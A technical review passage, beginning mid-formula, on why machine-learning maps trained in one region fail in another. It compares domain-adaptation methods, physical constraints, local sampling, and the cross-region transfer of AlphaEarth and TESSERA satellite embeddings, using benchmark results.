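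loss = prediction error + c × ‖C_A − C_B‖²

C_A and C_B are the covariance matrices of the features in regions A and B, the double bars stand for the sum of squared differences between their entries, and c sets the strength of the penalty. MMD, short for maximum mean discrepancy, uses

loss = prediction error + c × ‖mean of φ(z) in A − mean of φ(z) in B‖²

where z are the features and φ expands them into a very long list of quantities, so that equal means imply equal distributions. With several training regions, the penalty covers every pair of them.

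Both penalties treat differences between regions as irrelevant to the prediction, like the colour of the light in two sets of images. They do harm when the difference matters. Suppose yield is 2 × rain + 3 everywhere, with rain scores of 1, 2 and 3 in region A and 3, 4 and 5 in region B. Rain alone predicts every yield exactly, but its distribution differs between the regions. The simplest way for a network to satisfy a strong penalty is to ignore rain, but it then predicts the average yield, 9, for every field, with errors as large as 4. In Ben-David's bound, the penalty shrinks the divergence between the regions but can increase the error of the best shared model.

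*Group DRO*, short for distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the error in whichever training region has the largest one:

loss = max over regions g of (average error in g)

Suppose one model has errors of 1, 2 and 9 in three regions, and another has errors of 4, 5 and 6. Ordinary training with equal shares of data from each region favors the first, because its average error is 4 rather than 5. Group DRO favors the second, because its largest error is 6 rather than 9. Minimizing the largest error limits the error on any mixture of the training regions, since a weighted average can't exceed its largest term, but this limit doesn't apply to a region unlike all of them. Group DRO can also put too much weight on a region whose errors are large only because its measurements are noisy.

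The standard test of these methods on satellite images came from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021. Its FMoW data set covers 62 types of building and land use in over 200 countries, and the main score is accuracy on the worst continent. In PovertyMap, also part of WILDS, models predict household wealth in African countries that are missing from the training data. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured wealth in urban or rural places, whichever is lower. Crasto and Rolf (2025), in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts*, reran the methods with newer networks. They included invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which seeks features that make the same final layer the best one in every region.

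| Training method | FMoW, overall accuracy | FMoW, worst continent | PovertyMap, overall correlation | PovertyMap, worse of urban and rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.1% | 47.6% | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| IRM | 64.7% | 48.4% | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| CORAL | 65.3% | 49.4% | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Group DRO | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 0.41 |

On FMoW, the special training methods scored 0.8 to 2.4 points higher than ordinary training on the worst continent, but about 2 points lower overall. On PovertyMap, they all did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

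The gains on FMoW also depend on the set-up. On the same benchmark, Yao's group found that group DRO was 3.7 points worse than ordinary training on the worst-performing continent, while CORAL was 1.7 points better and MMD 0.6 points better. Ordinary training reached only 34.9 percent there, compared with 47.6 percent with the large pretrained network that Crasto and Rolf used. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the choice of network probably mattered more than the choice among these training methods. Fries and colleagues found no reliable gain at their flux towers, and they note that earlier benchmarks with other kinds of data led to the same conclusion.

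### Relating a new region to familiar ones

CORAL and MMD look for one model that suits all regions. Yao's group instead lets the regions differ. Their method, D³G, is a network with one shared part and a separate final layer for each training region. For a new region t, it averages the predictions of these layers:

prediction = Σ a(d, t) × f_d(x) / Σ a(d, t)

Here f_d is the model for training region d, and a(d, t) measures how closely regions d and t are related. This measure combines a fixed part, such as geographic closeness, with a part that the network learns. During training, the method also makes predictions for each region using the other regions' layers, which improves the layers for regions with little data.

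Averaging models from several training regions with suitable weights works if related regions have similar relations between predictors and response, and if the training data include close relatives of the new region. For example, yield might be 2 × rain + 3 in a training region with soil quality 1, and 2 × rain + 6 in another with soil quality 2. For a new region with soil quality 1.6, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 give the correct formula, 2 × rain + 4.8, without a soil map. For a region with soil quality 3, the correct formula is 2 × rain + 9, and any weighted average of the two models predicts at least 3 too low.

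Yao and colleagues prove a bound on the extra error in a new region. Up to constant factors, it is

B + √( (C/n) / (N × Bʳ) )

where B is how distant a training region may be and still count, N is the number of training regions, n the number of examples in each, C the complexity of the models and r the number of characteristics that describe a region. Suppose r is 2 and C/n is 0.01. With 25 regions and B = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A smaller B of 0.05 uses closer relatives but too few of them, and the bound rises to 0.45. With 100 regions and B = 0.1, it falls to 0.2. The proof assumes that the regions' characteristics are spread evenly and that the relations between regions are accurate.

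The tests used satellite images and monthly temperatures in the 48 contiguous US states, where the task was to predict the next six months from the previous six. All the competing methods also received the location data.

| Method | Train on northern states, test on southern | Train on eastern states, test on western | FMoW, Asian countries | FMoW, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.445 | 0.328 | 26.1% | 34.9% |
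| CORAL | 0.401 | 0.283 | 25.9% | 36.5% |
| MMD | 0.409 | 0.279 | 25.1% | 35.5% |
| Group DRO | 0.413 | 0.434 | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| D³G | 0.342 | 0.236 | 28.1% | 39.5% |

The first two columns give mean squared error, where lower is better, and the last two give accuracy in the worst-off group. D³G had the best result in every column, with squared errors 23 and 28 percent below those of ordinary training. For the Asian countries, a plain average of the regional layers reached 26.9 percent. Fixed relations raised this to 27.4, and using both fixed and learned relations raised it to 28.1, but learned relations alone lowered it to 21.2. The learned relations did sensibly weaken the link between Turkey and two nearby countries, Syria and Saudi Arabia, where housing blocks look different.

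The advantage did not hold on every task. When Crasto and Rolf ran D³G on PovertyMap, the lower of its urban and rural correlations was 0.37, compared with 0.45 for ordinary training.

Their own framework replaces the list of regions with a location encoder, so the model can place a village near a border between its two neighbours. They train the encoder and the main network together with

loss = prediction error + 0.2 × error in guessing the region from the location embedding

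The second term encourages the embedding to reflect real boundaries, such as those between biomes. In one version the embedding simply joins the image features. In another, called FiLM, it determines a number by which to multiply each image feature and another to add. A further version uses it to set the relations in D³G. The scores for the worst group were:

| | FMoW | PovertyMap | Species photographs | Flickr photographs, USA |
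|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.6% | 0.45 | 53.1% | 48.1% |
| Embedding from GeoCLIP added | 52.8% | 0.53 | 70.7% | 49.2% |
| Best version with the extra loss term | 55.8% | 0.57 | 71.1% | 49.2% |

Most of the gain comes from adding GeoCLIP embeddings rather than from the extra term. The bottom row also shows the best result from six or eight versions for each data set. The best version for FMoW, D³G with GeoCLIP, scored only 0.46 on PovertyMap, and the best version for PovertyMap, FiLM with GeoCLIP, did worse than ordinary training on species photographs. Someone mapping a region without labels could not tell which version to choose.

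The benchmarks behind these gains mostly pose an easier problem than prediction in new areas, which may be why the gains seem to contradict the finding of Milà's group that coordinates make random forests worse there. Crasto and Rolf define the shift as a new mixture of the same regions, so a model may learn that a certain species lives in a certain biome and reuse this in the test. PovertyMap is an exception because it holds out whole countries, yet GeoCLIP embeddings still raised the lower correlation there from 0.45 to 0.53. GeoCLIP was trained on photographs from all over the world, so its embeddings carry some information about those countries that raw coordinates lack.

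### Physical laws

A law of physics holds in every region, so it can supply the stable relation that the data do not. The bed under the Greenland ice sheet is an example. Radar has measured it only along scattered flight lines, but satellites record the height and speed of the ice surface everywhere. Ice does not vanish, so

∇·((s − b) v) = ȧ

where s is the height of the surface, b the height of the bed, v the ice velocity and ȧ the net gain of ice, corrected for changes in thickness. In a channel of constant width with no gain or loss, thickness times speed must stay constant. If the ice is 800 metres thick where it moves 100 metres a year, it is 400 metres thick where it moves 200 metres a year, even if no aircraft has flown over the second place.

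In *Improving Greenland Bed Topography Mapping with Uncertainty-Aware Graph Learning*, Tama, Alam and colleagues (2025) use this law indirectly. Their network learns from radar measurements and, where there are none, from BedMachine, a map based on the law. They report errors up to 60 percent lower than those of other methods in three parts of Greenland, and better accuracy in areas separate from the training data. But BedMachine also uses radar data, so measurements withheld from the network may still have influenced its training. The map is also least accurate where the ice moves slowly, because it relies on interpolation there.

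Few mapping problems have such a law. No conservation equation links the brightness of a forest canopy to its biomass, and a known formula doesn't help if one of its inputs is unmapped, as soil quality is in the crop example. Adding physics to part of a model also doesn't make the learned part general, as the hybrid weather models' failure on the mirrored Earth shows.

### A few measurements from the new region

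Only local measurements can reveal that a relation has changed. Modellers can use them to correct the old model or to fit a new one. Suppose that in region B each unit of rain adds 3 to the yield instead of 2, and that the old model's predictions are also 3 too low on average. Rain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and yields scatter around the true relation with a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable scatter.

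| Fields measured in B | Old model | Old model plus its average error in B | Line fitted to B alone | Ten-predictor linear model fitted to B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 10 | 2.3 | 6.0 | – |
| 8 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 | – |
| 16 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 10.9 |
| 32 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Correcting the old model with data from four fields removes more than three quarters of its error, but the error can never fall below 1 because the slope is still wrong. A new line fitted only to local data does as well with seven fields, while a new model with nine irrelevant predictors besides rain needs about 50. So the old data are most valuable when there are few local measurements and many predictors. Rojas-Carulla's group suggests a compromise that takes the stable relations from the training regions and learns the rest from local examples.

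Stark, Sopasakis and Hall (2026), in *When local gains fail to transfer*, tested whether a linear classifier could use satellite embeddings from the year before a wildfire to distinguish land that later burned from nearby land that did not. They studied fires in Rhodes, Evros, Cáceres and Tenerife, and divided each fire area into blocks five kilometres wide. They trained one classifier on three of the fires plus 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 blocks from the fourth, the target, and another on the target blocks alone. If adding local blocks restores accuracy, the embeddings contain the necessary information and only the rule learned from the other fires was wrong.

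Training on eight blocks from the target region gave a better classifier than training on 59,000 labelled pixels from other regions. Classifiers trained in other regions lost 0.15 to 0.18 in AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a burned pixel above an unburned one. The directions of the classifiers' weight vectors were also nearly unrelated across regions, as would be expected if the relationship between the inputs and burning differed between them.

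Each fire area has 39 to 90 blocks and about 20,000 labelled pixels, so eight blocks make up 9 to 21 percent of the blocks and hold some 1,800 to 4,100 labelled pixels. Some of them border the test blocks, so closeness may account for part of the gain. The result shows that mapping part of a new fire improves prediction more than a large archive of distant fires does, but it doesn't show that a handful of labelled points is enough.

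Training data from the same landscape can substitute for data from the target itself. A classifier trained on a 2023 fire near Athens reached an AUC of 0.772 on a fire that burned twelve kilometres away a year later. That was 0.04 lower than the AUC of a classifier trained within the later fire, while classifiers trained in other regions scored 0.09 to 0.18 lower. Training on the nearby and distant fires together gave the best result. The comparison includes only one pair of nearby fires, so it may not represent other landscapes.

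The weather generator UniGIO improved markedly with data from a tenth of the local stations, which agrees with the wildfire results. Methods that use no local labels rarely gain as much. Feature alignment did not help on PovertyMap, and D³G gained 2 points on the Asian images. Spatial selection of predictors for Antarctic temperature produced the largest gain among these methods, but the original model had badly overfitted its stations. No study here compares all these remedies on one data set, and their scores have no common scale.

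### Where to measure next

Local measurements are more informative about a region when they are far apart. If a model's errors at 16 fields in one valley have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average is as informative about the whole region as the average from about two independent fields (16 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9). For a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to measure a few plots in each of many places than many plots in one place.

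On the road with two villages, the average distance to the nearest plot is 48.5 kilometres. Adding a ninth plot one kilometre beyond the first village's plots, towards the second village, shortens that distance by about 250 metres, while adding one halfway between the villages shortens it by 12 kilometres. The same reasoning applies in predictor space, where a map of the dissimilarity index or of local point density shows where few plots have similar conditions, as in the western Amazon. A field crew using either map may still sample a place where the model is already right.

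Plots placed to fill gaps are not a probability sample, so they give a biased estimate of the map's accuracy. A surveyor can get most of the benefits of both gap-filling and probability sampling by dividing the region into equal parts and drawing one or two places at random in each. The plots then cover the region fairly evenly, and each place has a known chance of selection. The surveyor can first use the plots to estimate the existing map's accuracy without bias, then add them to the training data.

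## Do pretrained satellite embeddings transfer across regions?

Mapmakers can now download predictors instead of choosing and preparing them all themselves. Two data sets offer an embedding for nearly every 10-metre pixel of land in each year, calculated from that year's satellite data. AlphaEarth Foundations, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, gives 64 numbers per pixel, and TESSERA, from the University of Cambridge, gives 128. Users add their own labels from field plots or surveys and train a small model, such as a random forest, on the embeddings. The networks that produce the embeddings were trained on images from across the world, so a model that uses the embeddings in one country might also work in another.

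### From a year of images to one list of numbers

AlphaEarth's encoder compresses a year of optical and radar images of a place into an embedding of 64 numbers per pixel. *Scalable Geospatial Data Generation Using AlphaEarth Foundations Model* (Houriez, Pilarski and colleagues, 2025) describes its training. The network has to reconstruct several kinds of data from the embedding, including elevation, climate and land cover, so the embedding must retain information that helps with this. A second copy of the encoder receives incomplete images and must produce the same embedding, which makes gaps in the record matter less. Another network turns Wikipedia text about the place into an embedding, and training makes the text and image embeddings more similar. A penalty keeps the embeddings spread out. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) report in *Harvesting AlphaEarth* that the training set has about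 3 billion images from about 5 million locations.

TESSERA handles each pixel separately. Ball, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TESSERA v2*, describe the newest version, which reads the pixel's optical and radar measurements together with the day of the year on which the satellite took them. During training, the network receives two random samples of 8 or 16 dates from the same pixel and year, and turns each sample into a list of outputs. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, across many pixels, between output i from the first sample and output j from the second. The main part of the loss, called Barlow Twins, is

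loss = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The first sum shrinks when an output stays the same regardless of which dates are sampled. The second, with λ = 0.005, shrinks when different outputs carry different information. The full network has 2 billion parameters, and one pass over the planet would take a single data-centre chip about 100 years, so Ball's group trained a network of 44 million parameters to imitate it.

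### Worldwide images, local labels

Making a map from embeddings involves two learned steps. The first, which turns images into embeddings, is trained on places all over the world, so embedding an Indian wheat field requires much less extrapolation than it would for a network trained only on images of Kansas. The second, which predicts crop type from the embeddings, is still trained on labels from Kansas. Its predictor space is the space of embeddings, and its training support is the part of that space that the Kansas labels cover.

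If the encoder gives wheat similar embeddings on both continents, regardless of haze or the number of clear days, the Kansas labels also cover Indian wheat. Global pretraining could therefore widen the training support without new labels. But neither TESSERA nor AlphaEarth is directly trained to produce this similarity. TESSERA's main loss compares two samples from the same pixel and has no term that pulls the embeddings of a Kansas field and an Indian one together. AlphaEarth's embeddings must help reconstruct elevation and climate, which differ between the two places. Even identical embeddings would not be enough to predict a response such as yield if the regions differ in unmapped drivers.

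### New tasks in familiar places

For the largest test of TESSERA v2, Ball's group assembled 14 data sets that had played no part in the network's development, but did not move a classifier between regions. The data sets cover tree species in Germany, farm parcels in France, crops in Austria, forest biomass in Finland, cropland in Togo and China, and eight urban variables such as population and surface temperature. On a scale from 0 to 1, TESSERA v2 averaged 0.647, compared with 0.614 for both the first TESSERA and a rival model, OlmoEarth, and 0.590 for AlphaEarth.

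These were new tasks, and some were in countries that such benchmarks often neglect. But for each data set, the group trained the final model on labels from that data set, so the scores measure how useful the embeddings are to someone who has local labels. The lead was widest with 1 percent of the labels, which helps surveys with small budgets. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benchmarks come from well-studied regions and that under-represented climates remain untested.

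Other tests within regions also favour embeddings under some conditions. *Temporal Sensitivity Analysis of Tessera Embeddings* (2026) compares them with training the same kind of network from scratch. The embeddings do better where classes differ in their seasonal growth or labels are scarce, but lose their advantage where classes differ clearly in colour and labels are plentiful. In *Embedding-based Crop Type Classification in the Groundnut Basin of Senegal* (2026), TESSERA matched or beat the alternatives and transferred well between years, but the study did not include a second smallholder region.

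### Across the Canadian border

Houriez's group did cross a border. The United States has a national map of vegetation types, which helps to explain wildfire risk, and the researchers wanted to extend it to Canada. They trained models on AlphaEarth embeddings from Alaska and the part of the contiguous United States north of 41.6 degrees latitude. For testing, they had map labels from two strips of Canada, each 90 kilometres wide, along the southern border and the Alaskan one. They also tested further south in the United States. The table gives the accuracy of boosted trees on 13 broad vegetation types:

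| Test area | Distance from the training area | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tiles inside the training area | next to training tiles | 79% |
| Canada, Alaskan border strip | up to 90 km | 83% |
| Canada, southern border strip | up to 90 km | 69% |
| United States, 38.6 to 41.6° north | up to about 330 km | 76% |
| United States, 35.6 to 38.6° north | about 330 to 670 km | 69% |
| United States, 33.6 to 35.6° north | about 670 to 890 km | 55% |

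Accuracy falls steadily to the south, as expected with growing distance and a changing climate. The low score in southern Canada has a different explanation, because the model did better up to 330 kilometres away on the American side than within 90 kilometres on the Canadian side. Houriez and colleagues noticed that the vegetation labels change abruptly at the border, although the landscape presumably does not, and that their predictions run smoothly across it. Some of the measured error may therefore come from the labels.

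The 83 percent along the Alaskan border overstates how well the model did there, because its macro-F1, which counts every vegetation type equally, was only 0.39, against 0.64 inside the training area. With 80 finer types, a random forest's accuracy fell from 71 percent inside the training area to 48 percent in Canada. Most of Canada lies far beyond both strips, and no labels exist there to check the map. The study also didn't compare the embeddings with ordinary satellite features, so it can't show whether they made the transfer easier.

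### Yields and crop types

Ma's group made that comparison for American farms. Their ordinary features for predicting yields were 80 summaries of how the reflectance and greenness of the crops changed over the growing season, plus monthly rainfall and warmth. They trained random forests in the eastern half of the Corn Belt and tested them in the western half, and the other way round. Each cell gives the R² for AlphaEarth first and for ordinary features second:

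| County-level response | Held-out states and years | Train east, test west | Train west, test east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yield | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.60 |
| Soybean yield | 0.75 / 0.78 | −0.28 / 0.53 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Share of low-intensity tillage | 0.47 / 0.48 | −0.35 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.21 |

In the first test, the training set could still include data from other years for the held-out state, and the two kinds of predictor did equally well. When models were trained on one half of the Corn Belt and tested on the other, AlphaEarth lost far more accuracy on yields. For tillage, or how intensively farmers work the soil, the result depended on which half was used for training. For single fields, the gaps were mostly smaller, and the two kinds of predictor performed similarly on cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests.

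Ma and colleagues then plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and found that the eastern and western counties formed largely separate clusters, overlapping only near the boundary. They did not plot ordinary features this way, so the conclusion that embeddings shift more between regions is an inference from the accuracies, though a reasonable one. They suspect the shift comes from the region-specific data that AlphaEarth learned to reconstruct, such as elevation and gravity, and from the Wikipedia text. Testing this would require a version of AlphaEarth trained without these data.

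The gap was largest between continents. A model trained on AlphaEarth embeddings in the United States and tested on Argentine soybean yields from 2019 to 2024 had an R² of −2.13, much worse than predicting the average. With ordinary features, R² was 0.27 over all six years but ranged from −0.29 to 0.30 in single years, so they were not much use either. AlphaEarth may have failed partly because its embeddings summarise January to December, while Argentine soybeans grow across the turn of the year, so each embedding mixes parts of two crops.

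Crop types are easier to recognise than yields, and AlphaEarth embeddings did transfer within the United States for crop mapping. In *Evaluating AlphaEarth Embeddings for Crop Mapping*, Goyal, Sar and colleagues (2026) used one county in each of five states, from California to Illinois, and trained models on four counties to map four crops in the fifth. The average macro-F1 was 0.82 with embeddings and 0.37 to 0.45 with sets of four to six hand-made features. The ranking reversed when they moved models between the United States and India for three shared crops. Embeddings kept 16 to 28 percent of the accuracy they had within a region, while features that describe seasonal greenness kept 60 to 93 percent. Models trained only on fifty labelled fields per crop from the target region did better than models that also used labels from the other continent.

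The Indian test put the embeddings at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to geography. Goyal's group averaged the hand-made features within each field's outline, but averaged the embeddings over a 2.56-hectare square. The median Indian field is 0.147 hectares, so the square is about 17 times as large and mixes in neighbouring fields. The crop also grew from late 2020 to April 2021, so the 2021 embedding misses its first months.

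A similar climate does not guarantee that a model will transfer. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reports that Murakami (2025) had limited success transferring AlphaEarth crop classifiers between northern Germany, Hokkaido and Michigan, which are all cool farming regions.

### Burned land and commuters

The wildfire study by Stark and colleagues shows how an advantage within a region can vanish outside it. Besides the embeddings, they tested 12 simple yearly summaries of vegetation and moisture indices from the Sentinel-2 satellites. The table gives the mean AUC over the four fires of 2023:

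| Predictors | Trained in the same fire area | Trained on the other three fires | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESSERA | 0.865 | 0.690 | 0.176 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.854 | 0.707 | 0.148 |
| 12 index summaries | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.055 |

The embeddings led the indices by about 0.1 where the model was trained and had no lead elsewhere. The two extra fires near Athens suggest that distance matters. For the 2024 fire there, training on the nearby 2023 fire gave an AUC of 0.772 with TESSERA and 0.649 with the indices. Training on the Evros fire, in the far north-east of Greece, gave 0.628 with TESSERA and 0.790 with the indices. This evidence is fragile, because TESSERA lost 0.29 in the opposite direction, from the 2024 fire to the 2023 one, even though the two are close together.

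A test on commuting gives AlphaEarth a better result, against different competition. Iqbal, Wongso and Salim (2026), in *Do Satellites See Commuters?*, trained a model on 1,925 American counties to generate the flow of commuters between every pair of zones. They gave it one of four pretrained encoders for the satellite data and applied it, without retraining, to 325 British districts and 14 cities around the world. The score is the common part of commuters:

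CPC = 2 × Σ min(true flow, predicted flow) / (Σ true flows + Σ predicted flows)

If two routes carry 100 and 50 commuters and the model predicts 60 and 90, the score is 2 × (60 + 50) / 300 = 0.73.

| Encoder | United States | United Kingdom | 14 world cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| RemoteCLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.598 | 0.388 | 0.122 |
| AlphaEarth | 0.568 | 0.515 | 0.111 |
| SatCLIP | 0.555 | 0.513 | 0.104 |
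| DINOv3, trained on images alone | 0.509 | 0.330 | 0.022 |

The American test set was a random tenth of counties, so only the British and world columns measure transfer. AlphaEarth and SatCLIP lost little in Britain, while the encoder that scored best in the United States lost a third of its score. But the comparison includes no hand-made land-use features and covers only one target country. Iqbal and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, which shows that the ranking does not depend on luck in training, but not whether it would hold in France or Japan.

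The result also depends on what replaces the census data that the model normally receives. The British test used random noise, as training often had. With zeros instead, AlphaEarth's British score fell from 0.515 to 0.249. In the 14 cities, every encoder scored much lower than the classical gravity model, which predicts flows from populations and distance, scores on American data (about 0.32). Some of these cities also differ in size from the training areas. London has 932 zones, about five times as many as the largest training area.

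### Finding a solar farm from its embedding

Embeddings might transfer poorly across regions because they encode location. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings contain this information, using 284 solar farms in eight European countries. Solar panels look much the same everywhere, so differences between the farms' embeddings should come mostly from their location and surroundings. The researchers trained models to predict each farm's coordinates from its embedding, and kept farms within 25 kilometres of each other in the same fold.

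| Input | Mean error of the predicted location | Correlation between distance in the input and on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | 180 km | 0.75 |
| TESSERA v1.1 | 236 km | 0.42 |
| TESSERA v1 | 257 km | 0.39 |
| 13 Sentinel-2 bands at the farm's centre | 392 km | 0.29 |

Random guesses within the range of the training farms were 1,350 kilometres off, but this is a weak baseline because 231 of the 284 farms are in Spain. Always guessing the middle of Spain would probably come within a few hundred kilometres of most farms. The Sentinel-2 bands are a more informative comparison, although they lack the seasonal record that the embeddings summarise. When the researchers held out whole countries, AlphaEarth's errors ranged from 157 kilometres for the United Kingdom to more than 1,500 for Romania, which has only two farms in the data.

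This doesn't mean that the embeddings store coordinates, because climate and the timing of plant growth both vary with location. A forest pixel's location could also be inferred from Ploton's ordinary predictors.

Like coordinates used as predictors, such information can help nearby and do harm far away. In the crop example, suppose that an embedding contains the rain score and a number u that rises from 0 in the west of region A to 1 in the east. Soil quality, which nobody has mapped, rises with it from 1 to 2, while rain is unrelated to u. A linear model then learns

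yield = 2 × rain + 3 + 3 × u

and fits every field in A exactly. With rain alone, it would be up to 1.5 off. Just beyond the eastern edge, where the soil still follows the same trend, u keeps helping. Now take a region B further east, where u runs from 3 to 4 but soil quality is back to 1, so that the true yield is 2 × rain + 3.

| Model trained in A | Error in B |
|---|---|
| Rain only | 1.5 too high |
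| Rain and u, linear | 9 to 12 too high |
| Rain and u, random forest | about 3 too high |

Yields may well behave like this in the Corn Belt, because counties differ in soil and farming as well as in weather. Nobody has tested the link directly by measuring both how much an embedding reveals about location and how badly it transfers on the same task. The available evidence is mixed, since AlphaEarth reveals more about location than TESSERA but lost slightly less accuracy when transferred between the wildfires.

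### Why the tests disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Places new to the final model | Compared with | Did the embeddings lead there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | none | other embeddings | not tested |
| Houriez and colleagues | Canadian border strips, southern United States | nothing | not tested |
| Goyal and colleagues | US counties in other states | 4 to 6 features per set | yes, clearly |
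| Goyal and colleagues | another continent | 4 to 6 features per set | no |
| Ma and colleagues | other half of the Corn Belt | 67 to 144 features | not on yields; mixed on farming practices |
| Stark and colleagues | fires in other regions | 12 features | no |
| Iqbal and colleagues | United Kingdom | other pretrained encoders | AlphaEarth and SatCLIP did |

The results differ partly because the baselines differ. In Goyal's American counties, AlphaEarth beat small feature sets that did poorly there, while Ma's group gave its baseline models features designed for each task. The predicted variable also matters, because telling corn from wheat requires only that the crops stay distinguishable in the new place, whereas a yield model must also get the amounts right. Goyal's group trained on four counties scattered across the country, while Ma's group trained on one compact region at a time, which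 makes a model more likely to learn patterns that hold only in that region.

American tests may also favour AlphaEarth, because it was trained partly to predict the National Land Cover Database, which covers only the United States. Goyal's American crop labels come from a government map based on satellite images, and the group did not check whether that map overlaps with AlphaEarth's land-cover records. AlphaEarth had no such advantage on Stark's European fires or on Goyal's Indian fields, which surveyors visited.

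The most consistent pattern is that embeddings transfer better between nearby regions than distant ones, though the evidence is thin. Stark and colleagues cite a study by Zhuang and colleagues (2026), whose AlphaEarth model of wildfire susceptibility in Victoria, Australia, transferred to two nearby regions substantially better than models based on physical variables. Similarly, TESSERA transferred successfully between the two fires near Athens, while performance dropped between distant fires.

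Transfer also depends on how the user trains the final model. In Stark's study, a classifier that used only the 2 to 16 combinations of TESSERA's numbers that varied most among the training pixels did better on every distant fire than one that used all 128 numbers without restriction. Within a fire, accuracy kept rising up to the full 128. A strong penalty on large weights had a similar effect, and it could be selected by just leaving out one training fire at a time. The paper gives two figures for the gain, an increase in mean AUC from 0.69 to 0.73 in one place and a change of at most 0.02 in another. Even the larger gain only brings TESSERA level with the 12 index summaries.
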